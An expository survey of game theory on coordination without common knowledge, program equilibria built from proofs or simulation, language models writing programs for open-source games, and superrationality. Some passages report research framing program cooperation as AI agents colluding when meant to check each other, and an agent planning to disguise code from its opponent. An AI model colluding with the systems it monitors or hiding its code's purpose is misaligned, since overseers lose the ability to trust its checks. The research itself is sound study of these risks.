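Uncertainty about timing can also prevent common knowledge. Suppose every message arrives, but either at once or a minute later. Ann has to wait a minute to be sure that Bob has received hers. Bob, who doesn't know how long the message took, has to wait a minute after receiving it to be sure that she knows this. Each further round of "Ann knows that Bob knows" takes another minute, and common knowledge requires infinitely many rounds, so they never reach it.

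Halpern and Moses show that a shared clock solves this problem if the message is certain to arrive within a known time. If Ann writes the time on a message that will arrive within a minute, it becomes common knowledge one minute later that she sent it. If messages might never arrive, the clock makes only the time and whatever follows from it common knowledge.

If Ann attacked immediately and Bob attacked on receiving her message, she would be alone for at most a minute, but Morris and Shin show that selfish generals without a shared clock would not follow this plan. Suppose each general gains 1 for every minute of joint attack and loses 2 for every minute of attacking alone, and the two delivery times are equally likely. If Bob plans to attack $y$ minutes after receiving the message, then $y$ minutes after sending it Ann thinks there is an even chance that he has started, so she waits until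 $y+1$ minutes after sending it. If Ann plans to attack $x$ minutes after sending the message, Bob has to wait $x$ minutes after receiving it to be sure that she has started. An equilibrium in which they attack would require $x = y + 1$ and $y = x$, which is impossible.

A public announcement informs everyone together, so agents don't need to exchange confirmations. Even this does not strictly create common knowledge, because people never take in the announcement at exactly the same instant. Halpern and Moses argue that it is often safe to ignore these small differences in timing, as the barbecue example did, but the two generals example shows that this depends on what each agent could lose in the interval.

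If the players can't meet, a mediator can inform them both. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* shows that this can restore the better outcome if messages fail rarely enough. The highest failure rate that still allows this depends on the payoffs. If each message has an independent 1% chance of failing, then when Ann receives hers, she can be 99% sure that Bob has received his. However, the players now depend on a third party that both have to trust.

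### Making a failed attempt cheaper

If the loss from attacking alone were less than 0.99 instead of 2, Ann would attack even without a confirmation, because the chance that Bob joins her is only slightly below one half. Bob would then attack after one message, and the induction would stop there.

Morris and Shin also consider keeping the loss from a failed attack at 2 but imposing it on the general who holds back as well. Holding back is then no longer safe, and a general should attack if the probability that the other will attack is above two fifths, which Ann's 49.75% exceeds. They also prove that if there is a 10% chance that the enemy is prepared, then under any communication system this game has an equilibrium in which the generals attack together at least 70% of the time. Whoever designs the game needs the power to impose the shared loss, and an agent that could previously hold back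 safely has a reason to object.

### What people do

A player who follows only a few steps of the induction would attack after a few messages. In a level-k model where a level-0 player attacks on learning that the enemy is unprepared, players at levels 1 to 3 need at most two messages from the other general before they attack. If 1% of messages fail, both generals receive two messages at least 96% of the time when the enemy is unprepared. Players who reason as few steps ahead as most of Nagel's subjects would therefore usually manage the joint attack that perfect reasoners fail to make.

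Direct experimental evidence is limited. Kawagoe and Takizawa (2012) tested several versions of Rubinstein's game in a laboratory. Their results generally did not support the theory of Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson (2001), which extends the game to players who choose whether to send messages or who have to pay to communicate.

In *You Better Play 7*, Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2012) studied how many levels of knowledge people need in a different coordination game, where two players do best if both choose the highest number. Everyone received advice to choose it. Some saw the advice only on their own screens, some also passed it to their partners and learned that the partners had read it, and others heard the experimenter read it aloud. The advice improved coordination in every case, and under some conditions people did better after passing it on privately than after hearing it in public.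 This shows that people can coordinate without common knowledge, but because no messages were lost in the experiment, it doesn't show how they deal with doubt about whether a confirmation arrived.

### Agents that exchange messages

Software agents, like the generals, cannot gain certainty by communicating over an unreliable network. If they run on one machine, they can instead use a shared memory, which all of them can read. Halpern and Moses point out that all the levels of knowledge then coincide. Designers can also build a convention into every agent before it starts, which makes the convention common knowledge without any messages.

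Rubinstein's induction is easier to avoid, because it applies only to agents that decide again, in their own interest, after seeing which messages arrived. Suppose the generals have orders to attack if the enemy is unprepared and Bob has received at least one message. Ann might want to back out when no confirmation comes, but if she obeys, they attack together 99% of the time, and the extra confirmations do no harm. Morris and Shin conclude that coordination will usually be easier for computer processes that follow a protocol than for people with different objectives. Software agents that act for competing owners also have different objectives, so they are more like the people.

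George Varghese and Nancy Lynch designed a randomised method that works for obedient agents even if an adversary chooses which messages fail. The agents communicate for $R$ rounds. One of them rolls an $R$-sided die, which the adversary cannot see, and includes the result in its messages. Each agent counts the levels of knowledge it has reached, and attacks if it knows the number on the die and its count is at least that high. The counts of two agents never differ by more than one, so they disagree only if the die shows the higher count. The probability of this is at most $1/R$, or 1% for a hundred rounds, and Lehnherr and Rajsbaum proved that no method can guarantee a lower risk. But a selfish agent might back out if its count equals the number on the die, because it may be about to attack alone.

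In Rubinstein's game, messages arrive intact or not at all, and the recipient always takes them into account. Messages between language-model agents can also arrive incomplete, and some agents act before reading them. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interfered with messages between agents working together on tasks, in more than 29,000 runs. The agents had no conflicting interests, so the study tested the unreliable channel but not the induction. About 80% of the runs in which a fault occurred failed. In a fifth of the failures with complete records, there was no immediate sign that anything was wrong. This rose to 76% when only part of a message's content had arrived. Confirming that a message has arrived doesn't protect against this kind of error, because the recipient doesn't know that anything is missing.

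The arrangement of the agents mattered much more than the choice of language model. Under communication faults, a flat arrangement completed 53% of its tasks, compared with about 3% for agents arranged in a sequence or a hierarchy. Switching to the flat arrangement rescued 19 to 27% of failed runs, whereas switching models rescued less than 5%. The flat arrangement helped mainly because it gave the agents another route to the evidence they needed when a message failed. When the same fault affected every route, Zhou and colleagues' methods for recovering the evidence failed too.

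## Programs that cooperate by proving facts about each other

Messages can get lost, and they contain only what the sender chose to include. If Ann and Bob leave their decisions to computer programs, each program can instead read the other's code before acting. In a program game, Ann and Bob each submit a program that takes the other program's source code as input and outputs an action in the original game. The two actions determine the payoffs as usual. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, meaning a pair of programs such that neither Ann nor Bob would gain by submitting a different one.

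The argument for defecting in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma assumed that Bob's choice does not depend on Ann's. In a program game, his choice can depend on hers, because his program can read hers and respond to it.

### Cooperating only with copies

Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. If Ann and Bob both submit CliqueBot, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If Ann submits any other program, Bob's defects against it and she gets at most 1. Two CliqueBots are therefore a program equilibrium.

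This cooperation is fragile. If Bob adds a comment to his copy, or writes it in another language, the two programs defect against each other even though they follow the same rule. Ann could give her program a list of acceptable opponents, but she would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it. CliqueBot is therefore little help with strangers, because both designers must agree on the exact text beforehand.

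### FairBot

A more flexible program would respond to what the opponent does, regardless of how its code is written. It could run the opponent's program, but two programs that simply run each other never finish, a problem they can avoid by randomising. Barasz and colleagues use proofs instead. Their FairBot searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A program's code can be written as a number, so statements about what programs do can be translated into statements about numbers.

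If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it, so no program can exploit it.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. This outcome is hard to predict because each cooperates only after proving that the other will, and neither is instructed to go first. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports posing a version of this problem to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, all of whom either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

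### Löb's theorem

Let $\Box X$ stand for the statement "Peano arithmetic can prove $X$". In 1955 Martin Löb proved that if Peano arithmetic can prove $\Box X \to X$ (if $X$ is provable, then $X$ is true), it can also prove $X$.

The theorem is surprising because anyone who trusts Peano arithmetic believes $\Box X \to X$ for every $X$, yet Peano arithmetic can prove $\Box X \to X$ only when it can already prove $X$. When $X$ is a contradiction, $\Box X \to X$ amounts to the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Peano arithmetic therefore cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

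Now let $A$ be the statement that Ann's FairBot cooperates with Bob's, and $B$ the statement that Bob's cooperates with Ann's. Peano arithmetic can carry out the following argument:

1. $\Box B \to A$ and $\Box A \to B$. This follows from the code, since each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. $(\Box A \land \Box B) \to (A \land B)$. This combines the two parts of line 1.
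3. $\Box(A \land B) \to (\Box A \land \Box B)$. A proof that both cooperate gives a proof for each.
4. $\Box(A \land B) \to (A \land B)$. This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. $A \land B$. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

Each FairBot's search therefore succeeds, and both cooperate.

The proof isn't circular, though it may seem to exist only because the programs would act on it. The proof of Löb's theorem shows why. Let $X$ be $A \land B$. A standard technique for building self-referential sentences gives a sentence $\Psi$ equivalent to "if $\Psi$ is provable, then $X$".

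Suppose $\Psi$ is provable. Then "if $\Psi$ is provable, then $X$" is provable too. So is "$\Psi$ is provable", because Peano arithmetic can check any given proof. Together these give a proof of $X$, so $X$ is true by line 4. So if $\Psi$ is provable, then $X$ is true. This is what $\Psi$ states, so the argument so far proves $\Psi$. Since $\Psi$ is provable, $X$ is true.

The argument uses only the fact that each FairBot would cooperate if there were a proof that the other did. It does not assume that they cooperate or that such a proof exists. There is no matching argument for mutual defection, because a proof that the opponent defects does not cause FairBot to do anything.

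A program that would defect at the last moment has different code from FairBot. Bob's FairBot would have read that code and found no proof that the program cooperates. This answers an objection Critch considers, that Ann's FairBot could gain by defecting once Bob's has found its proof.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 when it could safely have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw. In their facetious example, someone with a cold could think of the virus as "cooperating" by not mutating into something worse, but would hardly feel obliged to spread it in return. A more practical reason to exploit CooperateBots is that doing so may drive them out of a population, leaving programs that always defect with fewer victims.

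PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues designed to fix the flaw, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot, which always cooperates, fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it.

The second proof requires stronger axioms. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it cannot find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. To predict this, PrudentBot has to prove that no such proof exists. But if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. A proof that FairBot's search fails would therefore also prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore runs its second search in PA+1, which is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent.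 It then cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies, defects against CooperateBot, and is as hard to exploit as FairBot. If both searches used Peano arithmetic alone, PrudentBot would not even cooperate with itself.

Barasz and colleagues also proved that a program of this kind has to consider how its opponent treats third parties. A program that considers only how its opponent treats it, and that provably cooperates with FairBot, also cooperates with CooperateBot. They found no useful sense in which PrudentBot or any other program is best. Whatever program Ann submits, Bob could submit one that defects against hers and cooperates with every other program.

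### Searches that end

FairBot as described cannot run on a real computer, because its search goes on forever when there is no proof to find. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is a version of FairBot that stops searching once it has checked every possible proof of up to $k$ characters.

Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches. Let $\Box_k X$ mean that $X$ has a proof of at most $k$ characters, and let $p(k)$ be a statement about the number $k$, such as "two DupocBots with limit $k$ cooperate". If the proof system can show that $\Box_k\, p(k) \to p(k)$ for every $k$, then $p(k)$ is true for every $k$ above some threshold. The argument follows the same steps as before but also tracks the length of the proofs. Most of the proof of $p(k)$ is the same for every $k$, and applying it to a particular $k$ adds little more than the digits of $k$. The number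 of digits grows far more slowly than $k$ itself (a trillion has only 13), so the proof fits within the limit once $k$ is large enough.

Nobody has worked out how large $k$ has to be in practice. A closely related question is how much longer the proof of the conclusion can be than the proof of the premise. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists this as an open problem for mathematicians.

Another obstacle is that the time needed to check every text in alphabetical order grows exponentially with the length of the proof. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) point out that the theorem does not depend on the order of the search. If both programs try the right proof first, they cooperate within a fraction of a second. But the right proof depends on the details of both programs, so designers who want this speed have to agree on more in advance.

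DupocBot can cooperate with programs that are not exact copies of itself. Critch's theorem covers any two programs that cooperate when they find a proof that the other will cooperate. Their search limits can differ, as long as both are large enough and increase with the length of the opponent's code. But if an opponent's code is too complicated to analyse within the limit, DupocBot defects, even if that opponent would have cooperated.

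### The program that gives the benefit of the doubt

CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", reverses DupocBot's rule. Two CupodBots defect against each other when $k$ is large, even though CupodBot never defects against a program that cooperates with it and so seems nicer than DupocBot. A short proof that they defect would make them defect, so by Critch's theorem such a proof exists, and they find it.

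With the standard payoffs and large $k$, the outcomes are as follows, with the row program's payoff first:

| | DupocBot | CupodBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **DupocBot** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **CupodBot** | 0, 3 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Critch and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen to human institutions. Two organisations may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict that it will defect. If they open their records to each other, they may start defecting. Critch and colleagues advise organisations in this position to adopt rules more like DupocBot's before they reveal how they work.

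The outcome between DupocBot and CupodBot was one of ten open problems in their paper. They conjectured the result in the table, but Critch's theorem doesn't help prove it because neither program's action is self-fulfilling here. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, which suggests a symmetry argument, but they pointed out that the swap does not extend to the proof checker both programs use.

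*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved the problem for a proof system in which exchanging the symbols for the two actions throughout any valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The system adds these two symbols to Peano arithmetic, along with an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which.

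Suppose DupocBot plays $x$ against CupodBot. Swapping the two actions everywhere turns this into the statement that CupodBot plays the opposite of $x$ against DupocBot, so one of them cooperates and the other defects. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. This holds for every limit $k$. In a proof system that treats the two actions differently, swapping them could change a proof's length, so the argument would not settle the outcome.

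### Checking the results by computer

Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code, which took about two months and is about 159,000 lines long. Lean checks the proofs regardless of who wrote them, so a reader mainly needs to check that ten basic definitions mean what they should. About 96,000 of the lines prove a single fact, that the system can verify its own proofs without making them too much longer. Critch and colleagues had assumed a stronger version of that fact.

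The work also uncovered a mistake by Critch and colleagues, who had described a program that defects if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They gave its cooperation with CooperateBot as an easy example, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough limit, the program defects against every opponent. If the program finds a proof of the statement, it defects, which makes the statement true because its "if" part is false. The statement is therefore self-fulfilling, and the program finds a proof of it whatever the opponent does.

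### Proving that another search fails

Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs, including each program paired with itself. The other nine depend on an open question about the length of proofs.

One of the nine involves CupodTrollBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against DupocBot, it finds no such proof and cooperates. DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove within $k$ characters that CupodTrollBot will cooperate. To do this, it must prove that CupodTrollBot's search, which also covers proofs of up to $k$ characters, finds nothing.

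Such proofs don't always fit within the limit. For example, a program could search for a proof of at most $k$ characters that it will defect against its own copy, cooperate if it finds one, and defect otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, and the proof would be wrong. So it finds none and defects, but no proof of this fits within $k$ characters. A proof that the search fails can be longer than any proof the search covers.

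Duclaux and colleagues call the question of how many more characters are needed the bounded consistency problem. Anything follows from a contradiction, so if the axioms led to one in a short enough proof, CupodTrollBot's search would succeed. A proof that the search fails therefore also shows that no proof of up to about $k$ characters derives a contradiction from the axioms. The system can prove this for any particular $k$, if necessary by checking every proof up to that length. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that any such proof takes at least $k^\varepsilon$ characters for some $\varepsilon$ above 0, but nobody knows whether about $k$ characters are ever enough. If they aren't, DupocBot defects against CupodTrollBot.

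PrudentBot has the same difficulty. Duclaux and colleagues built a version with limited searches, which answers another of the ten open problems. But whether this version cooperates with DupocBot, or even with a copy of itself, depends on the bounded consistency problem. If proofs that a search fails are too long to fit within its search limit, it defects against both. The original PrudentBot could use stronger axioms for its second search, but the limited version can only be given a higher character limit.

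### Which equilibrium

If Bob submits DefectBot, the best payoff Ann can get is the one for mutual defection, which she gets by submitting DefectBot too. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium of the program game, and letting the programs read each other's code only adds other equilibria.

Duclaux and colleagues calculated the equilibria among eight programs. Four are in the table above, and the other four run the opponent's program against simple test programs to see what it does. TitForTatBot, for example, treats its opponent the way the opponent treats CooperateBot. Two of the pairings depend on the open question, and for these they assumed that proofs of a failed search do not fit within the limit. Their payoffs for mutual cooperation (2) and for defecting against a cooperator (3) match the standard ones used here, but mutual defection gives 0 instead of 1, and cooperating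 with a defector gives −1 instead of 0.

They found 21 extreme equilibria, which are the corner points from which all the other equilibria can be made by mixing. They fall into three groups:

| Group | Extreme equilibria | Chance that both cooperate | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full cooperation | 16 | 100% | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | 1 | 61% | 1.5 |
| Full defection | 4 | 0% | 0 |

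DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each player submits it with a probability of at least one ninth. In one such equilibrium, each player submits CooperateBot with probability two thirds and DupocBot with probability one third. A player who switched to DefectBot would get 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against DupocBot, which averages 2, the same as from cooperating. With the standard payoffs, DefectBot would get 1 against DupocBot, so the probability of DupocBot would have to be at least one half to deter the switch.

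Duclaux and colleagues simulated programs that meet at random and become more common when they earn more than average, to see which equilibrium a population might reach. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations reached full cooperation. Even a few DupocBots can spread in a population of DefectBots, because a DupocBot earns as much as a DefectBot when the two meet and more when it meets another DupocBot. DupocBot survived in every run. CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived alongside it in 955 runs, because the three programs cooperate with one another and so earn the same.

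The result depends somewhat on which programs are available. When Duclaux and colleagues added CupodTrollBot and a similar program that defects only against DupocBot, the proportion of populations reaching full cooperation fell to 97.5%. With the original eight programs and the opposite assumption about the open question, it was 95.9%. A more serious limitation is that these populations adjust over a very large number of encounters, whereas two designers who each submit one program without knowing the other's have no chance to adjust.

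Duclaux and colleagues treat this cooperation as a concern, using it to model AI agents that collude when they are supposed to check each other's work. Levine gives a similar warning about agents that can read each other's code.

### Strangers' programs

Two designers who both want cooperation may choose different methods. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) considers four programs: DupocBot, PrudentBot, CIMCIC and a program that simulates its opponent. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. The simulating program cooperates with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies its action. Every pair of these four programs cooperates and forms an equilibrium, but a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself cooperates with none of them.

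The fourth program sometimes cooperates by chance, even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot will cooperate with it only if PrudentBot's test allows for this. If $\varepsilon$ is 5%, a PrudentBot that requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot at least 90% of the time will cooperate with the fourth program, but one that requires 99% will defect.

Oesterheld mostly ignores limits on proof length, so PrudentBot's compatibility with real programs still depends on the bounded consistency problem. Even without such limits, some programs designed to cooperate are incompatible. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of FairBot variants whose cooperation can be proved only with axioms much stronger than Peano arithmetic. Any program of the same general kind as FairBot and PrudentBot that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with the more extreme members of this family.

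Barasz and colleagues expect that in games with several good outcomes, the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot would leave the players with a coordination or bargaining problem. Two programs that each cooperate when they find a proof must also search for proofs of the same outcome.

### Trusting the code

All these results assume that each program reads the code the other will actually run. Barasz and colleagues list the "perfectly reliable exchange of source code" among the most artificial features of their setting. If Bob can show Ann's FairBot the code of another FairBot and then run DefectBot, her program will correctly prove that the code it was shown cooperates, so it will cooperate and she will get 0. To prevent this, Ann would need an independent way to verify which program Bob is running.

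The code also has to be simple enough to reason about. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a large gap between their programs, which are a few lines long, and large neural networks. An agent that cannot prove what another will do might still be able to estimate how likely the other is to cooperate. Levine suggests logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them, and revises those probabilities as more proofs are found. But an agent that acts on such an estimate gives up FairBot's guarantee against exploitation, since a program it considers very likely to cooperate may still defect.

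## Programs that simulate each other, and agents that resemble each other

A program can run its opponent's program instead of proving facts about it. Suppose Ann and Bob each submit a program that runs the other's program and copies the action it takes. Ann's program starts Bob's, which starts a new run of Ann's, which starts Bob's again, and so on. No run can finish until the one inside it finishes, so neither program ever chooses an action. The method would work if only Ann used it and Bob knew this before choosing his program, because he would then do best to submit one that cooperates.

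### Tit for tat within a single move

Oesterheld's remedy, in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), is the simulating program mentioned earlier, which cooperates with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise simulates the opponent's program and copies its action. When two such programs meet, their simulations of each other form a chain of runs, and each run has a probability $\varepsilon$ of ending it. The chain therefore contains $1/\varepsilon$ runs on average, or 20 if $\varepsilon$ is 5%, and the probability that it goes on forever is zero. The last run cooperates without simulating the opponent, and each earlier run copies that action, so both players cooperate.

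The program resembles tit for tat, with the innermost run corresponding to the first round. Oesterheld turned other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs in the same way and proved that the programs inherit properties of those strategies.

If Bob submits DefectBot instead, Ann's program cooperates with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise copies his defection. With the standard payoffs, he gets

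$$3\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon) = 1 + 2\varepsilon,$$

which is no more than the 2 he would get from mutual cooperation as long as $\varepsilon$ is at most one half. Defecting only some of the time doesn't help him. If his program defects with probability $q$, he gains $q$ on average from his own defections. But Ann's program then defects with probability $(1-\varepsilon)q$, which costs him 2 each time. His program can't cooperate in simulations and defect in the real game, because it receives the same input, Ann's code, in both.

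Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that simulation also works on programs too complicated to prove anything about, such as large neural networks. Its main drawback is the computing time it takes. In the podcast episode *49*, Filan (2026) suggested to Oesterheld that a small $\varepsilon$ means many runs that add nothing, whereas the proof that two FairBots cooperate takes a fixed amount of work. Oesterheld replied that software could recognise the pattern and draw the length of the chain at random, without carrying out the runs.

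Oesterheld's program also cooperates with CooperateBot, although it could get 3 by defecting. Oesterheld doubts that this is always a mistake. Bob might have chosen at random between CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, which does to Ann's program whatever her program does to CooperateBot. If her program defects against CooperateBot, she gets 3 instead of 2 when Bob has submitted CooperateBot, but at most 1 instead of 2 when he has submitted TitForTatBot. She therefore gains nothing on average by exploiting CooperateBot if TitForTatBot is at least as likely. (Bob needs to include further programs in his random choice to stop her from exploiting TitForTatBot itself.) It would be safe to exploit something that nobody designed as a strategy, such as a rock with "cooperate" written on it, but only if Ann's program could identify it as such.

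### Three players, and simulation at a price

With three players, a program that simulates both of the others starts an average of $2(1-\varepsilon)$ new simulations. If $\varepsilon$ is 5%, that average is 1.9, and the process has about a 5% chance of ever ending. In some games, a program can avoid this problem by simulating only one randomly chosen opponent. This works in a three-player prisoner's dilemma, where players can punish a defector by defecting themselves. It fails in games where players must punish a specific defector, because a player who defects in a simulation may only be punishing someone else.

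In Cooper and colleagues' solution, each program first picks at random how many levels of simulation to use. It then controls the random numbers that the simulated programs receive, so that they use fewer levels. This lets it run every player's program at every lower level and respond to the whole history, as in a repeated game. If all the programs share a source of random numbers, they can sustain any feasible combination of payoffs that gives every player more than their minimax value. The running time is manageable if the programs store and reuse results.

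Simulation achieves less without shared random numbers. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates with 30 gold pieces get 10 each if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does, but one lawyer can't stop a defector. The threat of two lawyers would deter a pirate who was sure to defect.

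But if the first pirate's program defects three quarters of the time, each of the other two programs detects a defection in its simulations at most three quarters of the time. Because their random numbers are independent, one may detect a defection when the other doesn't. Both hire lawyers at most nine sixteenths of the time, so the first pirate gets 10.75 on average, which is better than cooperating. If the others respond to a defection by defecting, the first pirate still averages more than 10. Cooper and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, full cooperation can't be an equilibrium here if the programs get information about each other only through simulation and don't share random numbers. Such programs can make full cooperation an equilibrium in games like the standard prisoner's dilemma, where each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff whatever the others do.

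In 2023 Vojtěch Kovařík, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied games in which only one player can simulate the other, and has to pay to do it. In a simple trust game, Ann has \$3, which she can keep or send to Bob. If she sends it, it doubles, and Bob can either keep all \$6 or return \$4. Before she decides, Ann can pay 30 cents to simulate Bob's program and find out what it will do. Because simulating him costs money, she wouldn't do it if she were sure that he would return the \$4. But if Bob were sure that she wouldn't simulate him, he would keep all \$6.

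They can reach an equilibrium by choosing at random. Ann simulates Bob's program two thirds of the time and otherwise trusts him, so he gets \$2 on average whether he is honest or not. He cheats by keeping everything one time in ten, which makes simulating him worth exactly the 30 cents it costs her. Bob cheats less often if simulation costs less, but he still cheats sometimes as long as it costs anything.

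### Language models that write the programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, studied what happens when language models write the programs. They first tested whether models could understand such code by asking them to predict how 239 programs, written by people for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, would behave. For each program, the models predicted whether it would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. Its accuracy was still 84% after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it was not just recognising familiar names.

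Next, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played each other in ten-round matches. Each program could read its opponent's code during the match. Between matches, each agent saw its opponent's last program and the results so far, and wrote a new program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents only to maximise their score, told others to do so as cooperatively as possible, and told a third group that they could deceive their opponents. Each pairing played ten matches, and they repeated this ten times.

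In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time, and many ended up as variants of tit for tat. They analysed the opponent's code most in the first match and much less after that. The agents still responded to each other, mainly by rewriting their programs between matches. GPT-4o, which classified the strategies, judged that only about 10% of the programs written after the first match had no clear link to the opponent's previous program.

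The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against exploitation. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they made much use of misleading code, but they didn't score much higher than their opponents. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, one deceptive agent wrote a program that simulated the opponent's next move, and planned to disguise the simulation as a simple rule of thumb.

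Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated populations in which the more successful kinds of agent became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the coin game, the agents told only to maximise their score took over.

They describe these outcomes as approximate program equilibria, but the evidence for this is limited. In a program equilibrium, no player could do better by switching to another program, but the populations contained only three kinds of agent. Ten-round matches also let programs reward and punish each other without reading any code, and the decline in code analysis suggests that they mostly did so. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether language models could write programs that cooperate in a single round.

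In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), Lin, Zhu and colleagues had a language model repeatedly revise a program in response to its opponent's code, using scores and automatic tests as feedback. This method solved several coordination games and a foraging task. They chose code because a language model can read it, whereas one neural network can't readily make sense of another's millions of parameters. The tasks required coordination more than resisting the temptation to defect, so the results don't show whether such programs would withstand a selfish opponent.

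### Playing against a copy

Two agents that can't read each other's code may still know that they are alike. If Ann plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of herself, and neither randomises, both will do the same thing, so she does better if she cooperates.

In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter extended this reasoning to people who are equally rational but not copies of each other, and called it superrationality. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Foundations of rational agency* describes a game based on his. Twenty people, chosen for their skill at reasoning about such puzzles, each receive the same letter and reply without consulting anyone. A person who replies C gives each of the other 19 people \$2, and a person who replies D gets \$5. Each person gets \$38 if everyone replies C and \$5 if everyone replies D. A superrational player expects the others to reach the same conclusion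 by the same reasoning, and so replies C.

Causal decision theorists judge an action by what it causes. They object that one person's reply has no effect on the other 19, so replying D earns \$5 more whatever the others write. Evidential decision theorists judge an action by what one should expect on learning that one has taken it. On this view, replying C is evidence that the others, who reason similarly, will reply C too.

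The evidential argument doesn't require exact copies. Let $p_C$ be the probability that another player cooperates given that Ann does, and $p_D$ the probability that the other player cooperates given that she defects. In the letter game, she expects $38p_C$ from replying C and $5 + 38p_D$ from replying D, so replying C is better when

$$p_C - p_D > \tfrac{5}{38} \approx 0.13.$$

In the standard two-player dilemma, the difference must be more than one half. A weak resemblance can therefore be enough in a large group, where each player can gain from many others, but not between two players.

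David Lewis argued in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma between two people who think very alike is equivalent to Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put \$1 million in a closed box only if it expected the player to take that box alone and leave an open box containing \$1,000. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both boxes earns \$1,000 more than taking only the closed one, but people who take only the closed box nearly always end up richer. Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational, so agents can't assume that a similar agent will accept the argument for cooperating.

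A third approach is functional decision theory, in which Ann chooses as if she were deciding the output of every copy of her decision procedure. This leads her to cooperate with an exact copy. With a near copy, she has to know whether the two procedures count as the same. The Effective Altruism Foundation says the theory still needs a rigorous account of similarity between programs. Oesterheld told Filan that people find it hard to judge how similar they are even to a brother, whereas running several copies of one program is routine.

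According to Duclaux and colleagues, reports in 2026 on a security incident described AI agents that ended their own runs to obtain information for others. This appeared irrational if each agent was acting only in its own interest.

### Seeing only how alike two programs are

Oesterheld and four colleagues proposed a game in 2023 in which each program receives a single number measuring its similarity to the opponent's program and chooses its action based on that number. The causal objection no longer applies, because if Ann submits a different program, she changes the number that Bob's program receives.

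Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the two programs look alike and otherwise defects. The measure wrongly reports that two copies are different with probability $m$, and correctly reports that DefectBot is different with probability $d$. With the standard payoffs, each player gets $2-m$ on average if both keep to the rule. A player who switches to DefectBot gets $3-2d$. Switching therefore doesn't pay when

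$$d \geq \frac{1+m}{2}.$$

If the measure misclassifies copies as strangers 10% of the time, it must detect DefectBot at least 55% of the time. It must also detect other programs that defect, including any written to look like the cooperative one.

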